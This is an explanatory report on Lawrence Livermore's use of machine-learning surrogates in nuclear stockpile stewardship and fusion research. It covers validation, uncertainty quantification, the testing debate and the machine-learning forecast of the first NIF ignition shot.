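# Machine learning in nuclear stockpile stewardship at Lawrence Livermore, and how it is validated

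## How warheads are assessed without nuclear tests

Through its stockpile stewardship program, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, maintains and assesses US nuclear warheads without nuclear explosive tests. Scientists at three laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, judge each year whether the warheads would still work, using computer simulations, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and records of the nuclear tests that ended in 1992. Since the late 2010s, Livermore has also used machine learning, mostly neural networks that imitate slow simulations. How much to trust those networks depends on how the simulations they imitate have been validated. Warhead calculations are secret, so most of the public evidence comes from Livermore's laser fusion experiments, which share some physics with warheads but differ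 in many other ways.

### Why testing stopped

At the height of the Cold War, the United States exploded about one warhead a week in the Nevada desert, according to *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016). After the Cold War ended, Congress passed a nine-month testing moratorium, which President George H. W. Bush signed in 1992. Bill Clinton extended it the following year, and the country has not exploded a nuclear weapon since.

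The decision to stop testing was political, and it came before anyone had shown that the laboratories could reliably assess warheads without nuclear tests. Clinton asked the Department of Energy to find another way to assess them. Victor Reis, then an assistant secretary at the department, led a small team from the three laboratories that proposed understanding the explosion in enough detail to simulate it, and checking the simulations against new experiments and old tests. The team expected this to cost $4 billion to $5 billion a year, about as much as testing had. Many in Washington doubted it would work. In 1999, when the Senate considered a treaty banning all nuclear explosions, Brent Scowcroft, Henry Kissinger and John Deutch warned senators that stewardship was too immature to replace testing. The Senate declined to ratify the treaty.

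### What the laboratories judge each year

Under a safeguard Clinton had attached to the treaty, the president would be prepared to withdraw and test if the secretaries of defense and energy could no longer certify a weapon type critical to deterrence. The annual assessment therefore covers both the condition of each warhead type and whether confidence in it requires a nuclear test.

Miller (2025), a former director of Livermore, describes the procedure in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*. The team responsible for a warhead presents its evaluation. Experts from the other design laboratory and internal "red teams" also assess the weapon independently. The three laboratory directors and the commander of US Strategic Command, who has a separate panel of advisers, then report independently to the president through the secretaries of energy and defense. In fiscal year 2025, Lawrence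 Livermore National Laboratory completed the thirtieth assessment cycle, which covered the B83 bomb and the W80-1 and W87-0 missile warheads.

The resulting assessment is an expert judgment, and Miller insists that it always was. The United States never tested any weapon often enough, or under enough conditions, to calculate its reliability statistically, and the devices it exploded usually differed from the ones it deployed. Measuring what happened inside an exploding device was also difficult. Designers could infer the total energy released but had to reconstruct most of the details by simulation.

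Designers tuned adjustable numbers in those older simulations until the output matched a test, often using different settings for different tests of related designs. In simulations dating from the 1960s, real tests even seemed to violate the conservation of energy. According to Miller, stewardship scientists solved that problem with better theory, better codes and new experiments, and they have replaced many of the tuned numbers with measured physics. They now check one simulation against all the past tests of a broad class of warheads, though no single approach yet reproduces the whole test archive.

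In the 1990s, nobody knew how the plutonium in warheads would age. Researchers at Livermore and Los Alamos examined old samples from the stockpile, modeled radiation damage, and made artificially aged plutonium by mixing in a faster-decaying form of the metal. In 2006 they estimated that the plutonium cores, or pits, of most weapon types would last 85 years or more. Twenty years later JASON, a group of independent scientific advisers to the government, found that the pits were "aging slowly" and raised no doubts about their present performance, according to *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang, 2026). The NNSA published only the summary of that study. Reis and colleagues had noted in 2016 that scientists still lacked complete data on how aged plutonium behaves when high explosive drives it inward.

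### Livermore's computers and its laser

Advanced Simulation and Computing (ASC) is the NNSA program that funds weapons simulation at the three laboratories. In 1993, its founders estimated that they had ten years before the last designers with test experience retired, and that by then they needed computers 10,000 times faster than the best then running. Livermore's share of the codes came to 15.7 million lines by 2021, according to *Applying HPC and AI/ML Capabilities for Stockpile Stewardship Mission*, a talk by ASC's director (Hoang, 2021).

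These codes now run on El Capitan, which Livermore unveiled in November 2024 as the world's most powerful supercomputer. Livermore moved it to classified production work in September 2025. Its peak speed is 2.79 quintillion calculations a second. In a day it can complete 3,000 three-dimensional weapon problems at standard resolution, or 170 at high resolution.

Weapons scientists get experimental data from the National Ignition Facility (NIF), the large laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. They use it to measure materials at the temperatures and pressures of a nuclear explosion, and to test whether components, including samples of plutonium, would survive a hostile environment. NIF is also the main US site for inertial confinement fusion, in which a rapid squeeze makes the fuel in a small capsule fuse. In December 2022 a NIF shot first achieved ignition, releasing more fusion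 energy than the laser had delivered to the target. The laboratory reports that a shot in April 2025 released 8.6 megajoules, while the laser's maximum output is 2.2 megajoules.

None of this is a test of a warhead, and NIF's history is mixed evidence about the reliability of simulation. When planners designed the laser, the best codes indicated that ignition was feasible, but NIF had still not achieved it in 2016. Reis and colleagues explained that small flaws and asymmetries distorted the capsules far more than modelers had appreciated; a supporting membrane 110 nanometers thick was enough to disturb an implosion. Miller takes the eventual success as grounds for confidence that the same approach works on warheads. That inference is reasonable but limited, because the fusion scientists succeeded by firing the laser, finding their predictions wrong and firing again, which warhead assessors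 cannot do at full scale.

### Verification, validation and uncertainty

*Believable Fake* (Hutchinson, 2016), a talk by a manager of simulation at Sandia, quotes ASC's formal terms for checking a simulation. Verification means "confirming that a computer code correctly implements the algorithms that were intended". Validation means "confirming that the predictions of a code adequately represent measured physical phenomena". Verification tests the mathematics, so a code that solves the wrong equations correctly can pass it and still fail validation, which tests the physics.

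Hutchinson describes uncertainty quantification as a list of tasks: "identify all sources of uncertainty", then "characterize and quantify uncertainties". The aim is to estimate how wrong a prediction may be and why. The usual method is to run a simulation many times with slightly different inputs and see how much the results vary.

All this takes a lot of computing. In Hutchinson's example, Sandia engineers wanted to predict how fast a punch must move to break through a metal plate. One detailed simulation took 82.5 hours on 48 processors, and a coarse one took 9.5 hours on four. The uncertainty study needed 100 runs. Since 100 coarse runs use about as much computing as one detailed run, the engineers had to use the coarse version and then work out how much error it introduced. They could at least compare their answer with tests on 19 real plates.

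Hutchinson also distinguishes validation, which covers the conditions of the experiments, from what he calls credibility, a judgment about whether the model is adequate under other conditions. He describes this judgment as irreducibly subjective. Most questions about an aging warhead fall under credibility.

### Margin against uncertainty

In 2001 the three laboratories began to express their confidence through a framework called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). Eardley and colleagues (2005), writing for JASON, wrote that QMU is needed because the testing moratorium rules out direct experimental checks. The National Academies compared QMU to the safety factors used in ordinary engineering, such as the ratio of the load a bridge can bear to the heaviest load it is expected to carry.

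The margin, M, is the distance between the expected value of a performance measure and the point at which the weapon would fail. The uncertainty, U, is how far off that estimate may be. With invented values of M = 10 and U = 4, the ratio M/U is 2.5.

Now suppose that the assessors used a fast approximate model in place of the full simulation, and that the approximation adds an error of 3. If that error is independent of the others, the two combine in quadrature, as the square root of the sum of their squares:

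U = √(4² + 3²) = √25 = 5

The ratio drops from 2.5 to 2 even though the warhead hasn't changed, because knowledge of it has become less exact. This calculation assumes the two errors are independent. If both came from the same cause and acted in the same direction, they would add up to 7, and the ratio would be about 1.4. If the assessors left the new error out, the ratio would stay at 2.5, which would be too high.

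The ratio is only as reliable as the list of uncertainties behind it, and it covers only one performance measure. A National Academies committee that examined the 2007 annual assessment found that the laboratories had explicitly applied QMU only to the performance measure presumed most important for each warhead. The committee also noted that Livermore and Los Alamos, unlike Sandia, cannot perform full system tests and so depend heavily on their codes to estimate M and U.

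### Surrogates and the shortage of data

The fast approximate model in that example is a surrogate, a model trained to reproduce the outputs of a slow simulation. Surrogates are useful because studying uncertainty requires many runs. Ten uncertain inputs, each tried at only a high and a low setting, make 1,024 combinations. Hoang estimates that validation and uncertainty analysis together increase computing needs about a thousandfold. At 170 high-resolution problems a day, a thousand runs would occupy all of El Capitan for about six days.

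Most of Livermore's surrogates are neural networks, which are long chains of simple calculations with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, researchers run the slow simulation on a set of inputs. They then adjust the weights in small steps to bring the network's outputs close to the simulation's, typically by reducing the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of outputs. The trained network produces outputs for new inputs almost at once. Hoang gives the example of a network that replaced one computationally intensive part of a fusion simulation.

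The error of a surrogate has two parts. If r is what would really happen, then

r − g = (r − f) + (f − g)

A surrogate, a neural network trained to imitate a simulation, can be wrong because the simulation differs from reality or because the network differs from the simulation. Only experiments can reveal the first kind of error, and a network that copied its simulation perfectly would still inherit every mistake in it. Researchers can measure the second kind by holding back some simulation runs and checking the network against them.

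The full-scale experiments on warheads are few and old, and most were not meant for checking computer codes. Schwartz (1997), in *Non-Explosive Nuclear Testing*, counted 1,030 US tests, excluding 24 held jointly with Britain, and classed 860 of them as work on new weapons. Thomas Scheber, a former Pentagon official, said at a symposium that Trachtenberg (2026) introduces in *Should the United States Resume Nuclear Testing?* that testing stopped so abruptly that the laboratories never had the chance to design tests for checking today's codes.

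The devices in the archive were also new when they exploded. Hopkins and Sharp (2019) therefore argue in *The Scientific Foundation for Assessing the Nuclear Performance of Weapons…* that a simulation's agreement with a test of a new device does not show that it can predict the performance of an old or refurbished one. The physics is strongly nonlinear, so a small change in the weapon can have a large effect. They accept that a truly predictive simulation may be possible, but ask how anyone would know they had one, since only a record of correct predictions could show it. Surrogates make this extrapolation problem worse because a plain neural network has little to constrain it outside the range of its training examples, whereas a simulation's equations still include known physical laws there.

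### The dispute over resuming tests

In September 2025 Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official at the National Institute for Public Policy, argued for nuclear testing. He wrote that stewardship is in most instances like "putting new civilian or military aircraft into service without ever flight testing them". Citing a 1987 Livermore report whose first author was George Miller, he noted that after an earlier testing moratorium, from 1958 to 1961, the laboratories found that a large fraction of the W47 warheads for the Polaris missile would have been duds.

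Miller wrote the reply that November. He argues that warheads never had the equivalent of a flight-test program, because there were too few tests and the tested devices differed from the deployed ones. He also says the refurbished warheads of recent decades are "no more 'new' than a refurbished 1980's Chevrolet", since their designs went through nuclear tests. He considers the failures in the 1987 report very unlikely to recur, because many date from early in the development of the modern stockpile. Schneider had claimed that a year of NIF's budget would pay for enough testing, but Miller puts NIF at about $400 million a year and the 1985 test program at $1.65 billion in today's money.

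Miller helped create stewardship, so he has an interest in the matter, and Schneider accuses the laboratories of having the same kind of interest. But Miller has also changed his mind, which gives his view some weight. In 1992 he told Congress that further limits on testing would be imprudent. His reply to the aircraft comparison seems to me the better argument for refurbished warheads, but it is weaker for the next warheads. Livermore is designing the W87-1, which it calls the first modern warhead that is "100 percent newly manufactured", and expects to certify it without a nuclear test. Miller says that the designs now under consideration stay within what has been well tested, but he grants that they raise harder questions than aging does. He also does not fully answer Hopkins and Sharp. He says that the program regularly predicts how weapons in their current state would perform, but there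 are no full-scale results to check those predictions against.

In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, later said that the tests under discussion were "non-critical explosions". Schneider (2026), in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, defends the order by citing US accusations of secret Russian and Chinese tests, including a Chinese one in June 2020. An underground experiment that the NNSA (2026) announced in Nevada on September 30 used chemical explosives to improve the detection of other countries' tests.

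Miller's own worry is that the laboratories are overconfident. He doubts that a few demonstration tests would correct this, because they would probably succeed. He recommends an outside review with access to the classified data, and says the last such review was in 1999. John Browne, a former director of Los Alamos who also opposes a return to testing unless it is absolutely necessary, suggested an independent review in *Nuclear Stockpile Reliability*, his response to Hopkins and Sharp.

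## Neural networks that stand in for simulations, 2017 to 2022

Livermore researchers were building surrogates of fusion simulations before the laboratory had one project for machine learning in its simulation program. In 2017 they used a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to search simulated fusion experiments, and found a promising, previously unknown configuration. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019) mention this success in *Scalable Topological Data Analysis and Visualization for Evaluating Data-Driven Models* and describe the growing interest in neural networks, which can handle images as well as single numbers. A Livermore team trained a network on 10,000 simulated implosions in October 2018 and had begun training on 100 million by August 2019, according to *Cognitive Simulation*, a 2020 talk by Spears, the physicist who led the work. Cognitive simulation, or CogSim,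 is Livermore's name for models that combine simulation, experimental data and machine learning.

The Advanced Simulation and Computing (ASC) program was meanwhile paying for several machine-learning efforts at Livermore. In 2019 the laboratory brought them together in the Vidya project, according to its project page. The project's researchers want to automate the parts of simulation work that now depend on an expert's trial and error. Livermore's weapons planners also want a virtual design assistant (ViDA), which would let one expert do more of the design process alone. They plan to increase automation by 2030 but have published no measurable target.

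The surrogate that Livermore documented most fully in these years came from a separate CogSim initiative, which the laboratory paid for from its own research fund. Writing for the laboratory in *Deep Learning Surrogate Models Could Hasten New Scientific Discoveries*, Thomas (2020) reported that it was already moving into weapons physics design. The tests its developers published are all on fusion.

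### How the MaCC surrogate works

*Improved Surrogates in Inertial Confinement Fusion with Manifold and Cycle Consistencies* (Anirudh, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2019) describes a surrogate called MaCC, short for "manifold and cyclically consistent". The team trained it on 100,000 runs of a simplified one-dimensional fusion simulator and kept another 10,000 for testing. Each run takes five inputs and produces 15 numbers, such as the energy yield and the temperature, and four X-ray images of 64 by 64 pixels.

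One run therefore produces 16,399 numbers, but they are closely related because the same physics determines them all. The team first trained an autoencoder, which pairs two networks. The encoder compresses a run's outputs, y, into 32 "latent" numbers, z, and the decoder, D, expands them back into images and single values. Training reduces the difference between the original and reconstructed outputs.

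The next component was the forward network, F, which maps the five inputs, x, to the 32 latent numbers. The decoder then turns these into a full prediction. Because the decoder was trained only on simulator outputs, its predictions tend to look like something the simulator could produce. The developers call such predictions "physically meaningful", though strictly they are only consistent with the simulator.

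An inverse network, G, works backward from the outputs to the inputs. It can't always succeed, because different inputs may produce the same outputs. The team used it to add a consistency loss, a penalty that grows when the forward and inverse networks disagree:

δ(F, G) = Σ ‖x − G(D(F(x)))‖² + ‖z − F(G(D(z)))‖²

The first term measures the difference between the original inputs and the inputs estimated from the predicted outputs. The second measures the corresponding difference when the process starts and ends with the latent numbers. Training the forward network minimizes its ordinary prediction error plus λδ, where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The main comparison used λ = 0.05.

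### What MaCC improved

Anirudh and colleagues compared MaCC with an ordinary network of the same size and layout, trained without the pretrained autoencoder or the consistency loss. MaCC's average error was 14 to 26 percent lower on all four images. It did slightly worse on the single-number outputs, accounting for 99.74 percent of their variation, compared with 99.90 percent for the ordinary network, so MaCC offers no gain in accuracy to someone who only wants the yield.

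The largest improvement was in self-consistency. The team varied one input at a time, predicted the outputs, and then tried to recover the input using inverse networks that were not used to train the surrogate. For two of the five inputs, the version without the consistency loss did worse than guessing the average. MaCC recovered between 53 and 70 percent of the variation. But the team had trained MaCC on almost exactly this criterion, so the result shows that the training worked but doesn't establish that the predictions are correct.

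The consistency loss reduced prediction error by up to about 30 percent when there were fewer training runs. But the autoencoder in that experiment was trained on the outputs of all 100,000 runs, so a team that could run only a few thousand simulations might gain less. MaCC's predictions also changed less when the researchers made small random changes to the inputs. This smoothness helps where training runs are sparse, but it could reduce accuracy where the real response is steep, as it often is in fusion.

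Average scores can hide such places. Liu and colleagues tested a closely related surrogate on 8 million simulations not used in its training. Its average error had leveled off long before they stopped training, which usually means that more training won't help. Yet pockets of large error remained, and some disappeared only after the team trained the network for twice as long. The pattern of errors resembled that of the simulated energy yield, and the physicists were most interested in the transition from low to high yield. Some of the images that the network predicted least accurately contained a faint cloud that the physicists suspected was an artifact of the simulator.

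### Putting error bars on the predictions

MaCC gave a single prediction for each set of inputs, with no estimate of its error. An assessor would have needed to get that estimate elsewhere to use the prediction in a margin-to-uncertainty calculation. Anderson, Spears and colleagues (2020) set out to supply one in *Meaningful Uncertainties from Deep Neural Network Surrogates of Large-Scale Numerical Simulations*. They used 92,630 two-dimensional runs of HYDRA, Livermore's main fusion code. Each run had nine inputs and produced 28 single numbers and X-ray images.

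Their method, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off a few randomly chosen nodes of the network each time it makes a prediction. The team repeated each prediction 1,000 times and took the spread of the answers as the uncertainty. The reasoning is that many different networks would fit the training runs about equally well, and the spread shows roughly how much their predictions would differ. The spread depends on the keep-rate, the fraction of nodes left on, and the method gives no rule for choosing that fraction.

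Anderson and colleagues chose it by calibration, which means that a 90 percent interval should contain the right answer 90 percent of the time. If p is the stated probability and p̂ is the share of held-out simulations that actually fall inside the interval, then

calibration error = Σ (p − p̂)²

where the sum runs over intervals from 5 to 95 percent. A 90 percent interval that caught only 80 percent of the answers would add 0.01. The researchers trained ten networks with keep-rates from 0.90 to 0.99. The best was 0.98, and none was perfectly calibrated.

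The team also tested whether the uncertainties made physical sense. Neutron and X-ray detectors both measure the time of peak fusion, so their readings should nearly agree. When the team set the spread separately for each output, the model assigned probability to pairs of times that the simulation never produces. When they set the spread in the 32 latent numbers and then decoded them, the two times stayed close. In the X-ray images, setting the spread separately for each pixel produced speckle that averaged out, leaving no visible uncertainty in the implosion's outline, while the latent method produced outlines that varied in shape.

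For this comparison, the researchers used a simple model that gave every prediction the same spread. It was perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish safe predictions from risky ones, so calibration alone isn't enough. The dropout model did better, because its uncertainty about the yield was about twice as large in a range of one input where the training runs were sparser. Researchers could use this difference to decide where to run more simulations.

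The study left three gaps. The team dropped MaCC's consistency loss, so the uncertainty estimates are for a different model from the one whose accuracy Anirudh and colleagues had reported. They also treated the autoencoder as free of error, although Liu and colleagues had found that its errors strongly influenced the final predictions. Finally, all the held-out cases were simulations, so intervals that contain the correct value for 90 percent of them may do so for far fewer real shots.

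### Correcting a network with experiments

Livermore mainly uses transfer learning to address the differences between simulation and experiment. Researchers train a network on many simulations, then retrain part of it, usually the last layers, on a few experiments. *Cognitive Simulation Supercharges Scientific Research* (2022), an article in the laboratory's magazine, S&TR, describes the first trial, which used laser shots at the University of Rochester and a small network with nine inputs and five outputs. After retraining on some of the shots, the network predicted the others more accurately.

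NIF was harder to model because its shots differ in so many ways that researchers rarely find more than a dozen that vary in only ten design parameters. Also, the most detailed simulations cover only the fuel capsule, not the hohlraum (the small cylinder that turns the laser light into X-rays), so their inputs are not the settings that experimenters choose. In *Cognitive simulation models for inertial confinement fusion*, Humbird, Peterson and colleagues (2021) therefore corrected the simulations' outputs instead of relearning how inputs map to outputs.

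They trained an autoencoder on seven outputs from 160,000 capsule simulations. For each of 47 NIF shots, they also ran a one-dimensional hohlraum simulation, which needs little computing power. They then retrained the last two layers of the decoder so that the autoencoder, given a shot's simulated outputs, returned the measured ones. The average errors on the seven most recent shots, which they never used for training, were as follows.

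| Quantity | Simulation alone | After retraining on 20 shots |
|---|---|---|
| Time of peak fusion | 9% | 4% |
| Duration of fusion | 50% | 14% |
| Deuterium-tritium neutron yield (logarithm) | 73% | 3% |
| Deuterium-tritium ion temperature | 200% | 7% |
| Deuterium-deuterium neutron yield (logarithm) | 87% | 7% |
| Deuterium-deuterium ion temperature | 300% | 7% |
| Down-scatter ratio, a measure of fuel density | 14% | 8% |

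These are large gains on real experiments, and holding out the newest shots is a fairer test than holding out random ones. But the starting simulation was poor, because the researchers deliberately used one that needed little computing and lacked the adjustments designers normally make to match earlier shots. The table therefore does not show how much the network would improve on an expert's best simulation. The yield errors are in the logarithm of the yield, and the corresponding errors in the yield itself can be larger. The test also included only seven shots, which had much in common with earlier ones. Humbird and colleagues chose these outputs partly because different NIF campaigns reach similar conditions.

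Livermore later used CogSim methods to forecast the first ignition shot. Correcting a warhead surrogate would require data from old nuclear tests or from experiments on parts of the problem.

### Networks inside a running code

The networks described so far make their predictions outside the simulation, where researchers can compare them with a full run. Others run inside the code, where their output becomes part of the input to the next step, so one mistake can affect everything that follows. Spears reported that a HYDRA test simulation ran 6.5 times faster when a neural network replaced its calculation of atomic physics.

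Vidya's mesh relaxer is a network of this kind, although it replaces an expert's judgment rather than a physics calculation. Many simulations divide the material into a grid, or mesh, that moves with it. When the material swirls, the mesh's cells can turn inside out and crash the run. To prevent this, the code relaxes the mesh by moving its points in ways that the physics does not determine. Too little relaxation lets the mesh tangle, and too much blurs the physics. In *Developing a Learning Algorithm-Generated Empirical Relaxer*, Mitchell, Kallman and colleagues describe deciding how much to relax the mesh as one of the main difficulties in running such simulations.

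Livermore researchers first tried training models to imitate experts. Kallman, Domyancic and colleagues, in *DISTLR [Directed Intelligent System for Targeted Lagrangian Relaxation] First Results in KULL*, used random forests in place of complex hand-written rules in one of the laboratory's codes. Jiang, Gallagher and colleagues (2019), in *A deep learning framework for mesh relaxation in arbitrary Lagrangian-Eulerian simulations*, trained a neural network on simulations that expert users had set up. A network in *Using Machine Learning to Automate Mesh Management for HYDRA Simulations* matched experts' choices with 98.73 percent accuracy. Even that accuracy may not prevent crashes, because a run involves a great many choices and a few bad ones may be enough to crash it.

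The Vidya team's relaxer instead improves by trial and error over repeated simulations. Salmonson, Yang and colleagues describe a similar system with two networks in *Using reinforcement learning to automate mesh management for HYDRA simulations*. One network predicts how a patch of mesh would evolve if left alone. The other sets how much to relax it, and receives a higher reward for improving the mesh with less intervention. A tangled mesh stops the run, so the failure is obvious. Excessive relaxation is more dangerous because the run finishes and looks normal. The reward discourages excessive relaxation, but it measures the state of the mesh rather than the accuracy of the physics, which researchers would have to check separately.

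*When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) describes a suitable test for networks that replace part of a code. The researchers put a trained network into a simulation of a collapsing star, started a new run and counted the steps until the code's physical checks stopped it. They also disabled selected outputs of the network to find which one had caused the failure.

### Surrogates that retrain during a run

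Livermore's later Autonomous Multiscale Simulation project (AMS) tries to catch neural networks' mistakes while a simulation is running. Many codes call a detailed physics calculation at every mesh point and time step, and these calls can take most of the running time. The older way to replace them was to run the full simulation, train a network on the results, then rerun the simulation with the network and check it, repeating the cycle if the check failed. According to LLNL's description of AMS, these networks generalize poorly to unfamiliar data and "fail silently", so they can corrupt the results without anyone noticing.

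*Autonomous Multiscale Simulations* (Bremer, 2023) describes an alternative in which the software estimates, at each step, how reliable the network is for each input, for example by how far the input lies from the training data. It uses the network where the estimated reliability is high enough and runs the original physics calculation for the other inputs. It then saves the new physics results, filters out near-duplicates and retrains the network on the rest while the simulation continues.

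The newsletter of Livermore's Center for Applied Scientific Computing reports tests on CHEETAH, which predicts the properties of explosives, and CRETIN, which models plasmas. The laboratory has released the software as open source under the name *Autonomous MultiScale Library* (Bhatia, Patki and colleagues, 2023). A similar scheme in surface chemistry gives some idea of the possible savings. In *Autonomous atomistic-continuum coupling through uncertainty-aware active learning* (2026), the network handled nearly every grid cell after 5 to 10 time steps, and the run reproduced the main trends of the full simulation.

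Falling back on the original physics calculation protects against network errors only if the uncertainty estimate is right. If the network is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low, the error passes the check. This risk is greatest in conditions unlike the training data, where the estimate is hardest to test. The fallback also can't correct errors in the original physics calculation.

### What verification and validation can mean here

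*Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, by Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025), makes 16 recommendations for adapting both kinds of check to trained models, checking the mathematics and comparing results with measurements. Jakeman works at Sandia. The paper presents the recommendations as a starting point for discussion, not a binding standard.

Programmers can verify an ordinary code by running it on a problem with a known answer and refining the mesh. The error should shrink at a rate that theory predicts, and if it doesn't, something is wrong. Neural networks generally have no such known rate. More data or a larger network may not reduce the error, because training can settle on a mediocre solution. Jakeman and colleagues recommend training the model repeatedly, with different samples of data and different random starting points, and reporting how much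 the error varies. They also suggest generating data from a network with known weights and checking whether training can reproduce that network's predictions. They consider a good score on held-out data insufficient by itself, because it does not show how the error depends on the amount of data or the size of the model.

Livermore's researchers did some of this before the guidelines existed. Liu and colleagues varied the size of the training set and the length of training, and found through their inspections that the team had scaled the X-ray images incorrectly. Anderson and colleagues found that repeated training with the same keep-rate gave very different uncertainties until they changed the loss function. The researchers did less to follow another recommendation, to compare a new model with the best alternatives. Anirudh and colleagues compared MaCC with a simpler version of itself, and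 Humbird and colleagues started from an untuned simulation.

Anirudh and colleagues call their 10,000 held-out simulations a "validation set", which is normal usage in machine learning. Testing against them was not validation in ASC's sense, because it involved no measurements of nature. In the NIF results, the one-dimensional simulation missed the deuterium-tritium ion temperature by 200 percent on average. A surrogate that copied it perfectly would have had the same error, despite an excellent score on held-out simulations.

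Of the Livermore studies described here, the transfer-learning work comes closest to validation, since Humbird and colleagues compared their predictions with seven real shots that they had kept out of training. That comparison supports the model only for similar shots. Jakeman and colleagues note that researchers often build models for conditions in which they cannot experiment, and must then estimate how much the error grows beyond the tested range. They write that reliable methods for estimating the error in a model's structure still need significant research when the model consists only of machine learning. A neural network surrogate of an aging or newly built warhead would face the same limit.

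## The forecast of the first fusion ignition shot, 2021 to 2025

In late November 2022, Livermore's CogSim team forecast that an upcoming NIF shot had about an even chance of ignition. On December 5, the shot released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. The forecast is the main public test of a Livermore machine-learning model against a future experiment. *Achievement of Target Gain Larger than Unity in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Abu-Shawareb et al., 2024) reports that the laboratory had never before applied the CogSim approach ahead of a shot.

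### A record that would not repeat

The forecast grew out of disappointment after a NIF shot on August 8, 2021. The shot released 1.35 megajoules, about 70 percent of the laser energy, compared with 0.17 megajoules from a shot that February. The fuel heated itself faster than it lost heat, which many physicists already call ignition, even though the shot released less energy than the laser delivered.

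The laboratory then fired four more shots, keeping conditions as close to the first as it could. Divol reports in *Dynamics and variability in near unity gain inertial confinement fusion implosions* that they released between 0.25 and 0.7 megajoules. He traces the differences to two main causes. Slight imbalances in the laser and capsules that were not quite round made the squeeze uneven. Capsule flaws and the tube used to fill the capsule also let capsule material mix into the fuel and cool it. Abu-Shawareb and colleagues estimate that the unevenness cut the yield roughly twofold and the mixing roughly fivefold. Small differences had such large effects because the design sat at the edge of what Zylstra, Kritcher and colleagues call the "ignition cliff", where self-heating either takes off or fails.

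The designers responded by raising the laser energy from 1.9 to 2.05 megajoules and making the diamond capsule about 7 percent thicker. HYDRA simulations indicated that the new design would tolerate more flaws. Its first test, in September 2022, produced 1.2 megajoules, but the implosion was visibly flattened. The designers adjusted the balance of energy between the laser beams to make the next implosion rounder. They did all this by conventional means and used machine learning only for the forecast, according to FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment*.

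### Working backward from the measurements

A simulation can usually reproduce a NIF shot afterward, once someone has adjusted its uncertain inputs to fit. Forecasting is harder because nobody knows beforehand how uneven the next squeeze will be, or how much capsule material will mix into the fuel. The CogSim team therefore used the 2021 shots to learn how much both tend to vary. Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023) describe the method in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion*.

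They described each implosion by eight inputs, including the amount of mixing, the timing of shock waves and several measures of how unevenly the X-rays pushed on the capsule. Detectors cannot observe most of these directly. They can measure results such as the number of neutrons, the temperature of the fuel, and the time and shape of the burn. The team used Bayes' rule to work back from the measurements, y, to the inputs, x:

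p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) p(x)

Here p(x) is how plausible experts thought the inputs x were before seeing the data, and p(y | x) is high when a simulation with those inputs comes close to the measurements. The result is a distribution over the combinations of inputs that could explain the shot.

The team mapped that distribution using Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves through the possible inputs in small random steps and samples most often where the fit is good. This takes about a million evaluations of the model, far too many to run in HYDRA. So the team ran about 30,000 two-dimensional HYDRA simulations of the 2021 design, trained a neural network surrogate on them, and used the surrogate for the evaluations.

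Kustowski and colleagues list seven measured quantities for eight unknown inputs, so quite different combinations of inputs can fit the same shot. *Causal Multi-fidelity Surrogate Forward and Inverse Models for ICF Implosions* (2025) makes the broader criticism that fusion surrogates built on a few summary features are "often under-constrained", and warns that inputs inferred from their outputs can lie far from the true ones. In principle, Bayesian inference represents this uncertainty by returning a wide distribution instead of a single answer, but the width then depends on the experts' starting assumptions.

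### From five shots to a new design

The team then combined the shots into one variability model, treating each shot's inputs as a draw from a common distribution with average μ and covariance Σ. The covariance describes how much each input varies and which inputs vary together. Kur, Gaffney and colleagues had built a simpler version in *Linearized neural network variability model of megajoule yield shots* and used it to find a region of designs whose yields would be especially erratic.

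This distribution was based on very little data. A full covariance for eight inputs contains 36 separate numbers, and the averages add eight more. The record shot and its four repeats supply at most 35 of the summary measurements that Kustowski and colleagues list. Expert judgment and the simulations must therefore have supplied much of the rest. In *Data-driven Prediction of Scaling and Ignition of Inertial Confinement Fusion Experiments*, Gaffney, Humbird and colleagues count "expert priors" among the ingredients of the forecast and describe NIF data as sparse and incompletely diagnosed.

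The variability model could be applied to the new design because it described physical causes that might also affect the thicker capsule. A bell curve fitted to the five yields would have described the old design about as well, but it could not have been used for the new one. The team had perhaps two weeks to make a forecast, too little time for another 30,000 simulations. Instead, they used stochastic collocation to choose a few dozen points that represent the variability distribution efficiently, ran HYDRA on the new design at those points, and used transfer learning to adapt the old surrogate. *Predicting N221204 observables from an ensemble of N210808 simulations*, by Kruse, Kur and colleagues, describes this method.

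Finally, they ran the whole range of likely inputs through the adapted surrogate to get a range of yields. The probability of ignition was the share of those yields above the laser energy.

The forecast thus assumed that roughly the same things would go wrong in the new design, and to roughly the same degree. Kruse and colleagues say they "modified slightly" the variability model to allow for the design changes. They do not say how, though the forecast depended on this judgment.

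### The published probabilities

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* states that the team finished its analysis in late November and showed the results to senior leaders a few days before the shot. The analysis put the probability of ignition at "just a shade over 50%". Kim Budil, the laboratory's director, told reporters much the same on December 13, the day the result became public.

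Later accounts give different numbers. *Design of the first fusion experiment to achieve target energy gain* (Kritcher, Zylstra and colleagues, 2024), which describes the new design, matches the laboratory's article, but Kustowski and colleagues give a different number. The team published its study in *Science* in August 2025, and Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* reported a much higher probability from it.

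| Account | August 2021 design | December 2022 design |
|---|---|---|
| Budil, December 2022 | not given | better than 50% |
| Livermore's article on the forecast | 17.3% | 50.2% |
| Kustowski and colleagues, November 2023 | 7% | 48% |
| Kritcher and colleagues, February 2024 | 17% | 50% |
| Abu-Shawareb and colleagues, February 2024 | not given | 14 times the older design's |
| *Science* study, August 2025, as reported by Gizmodo | not given | 74% |

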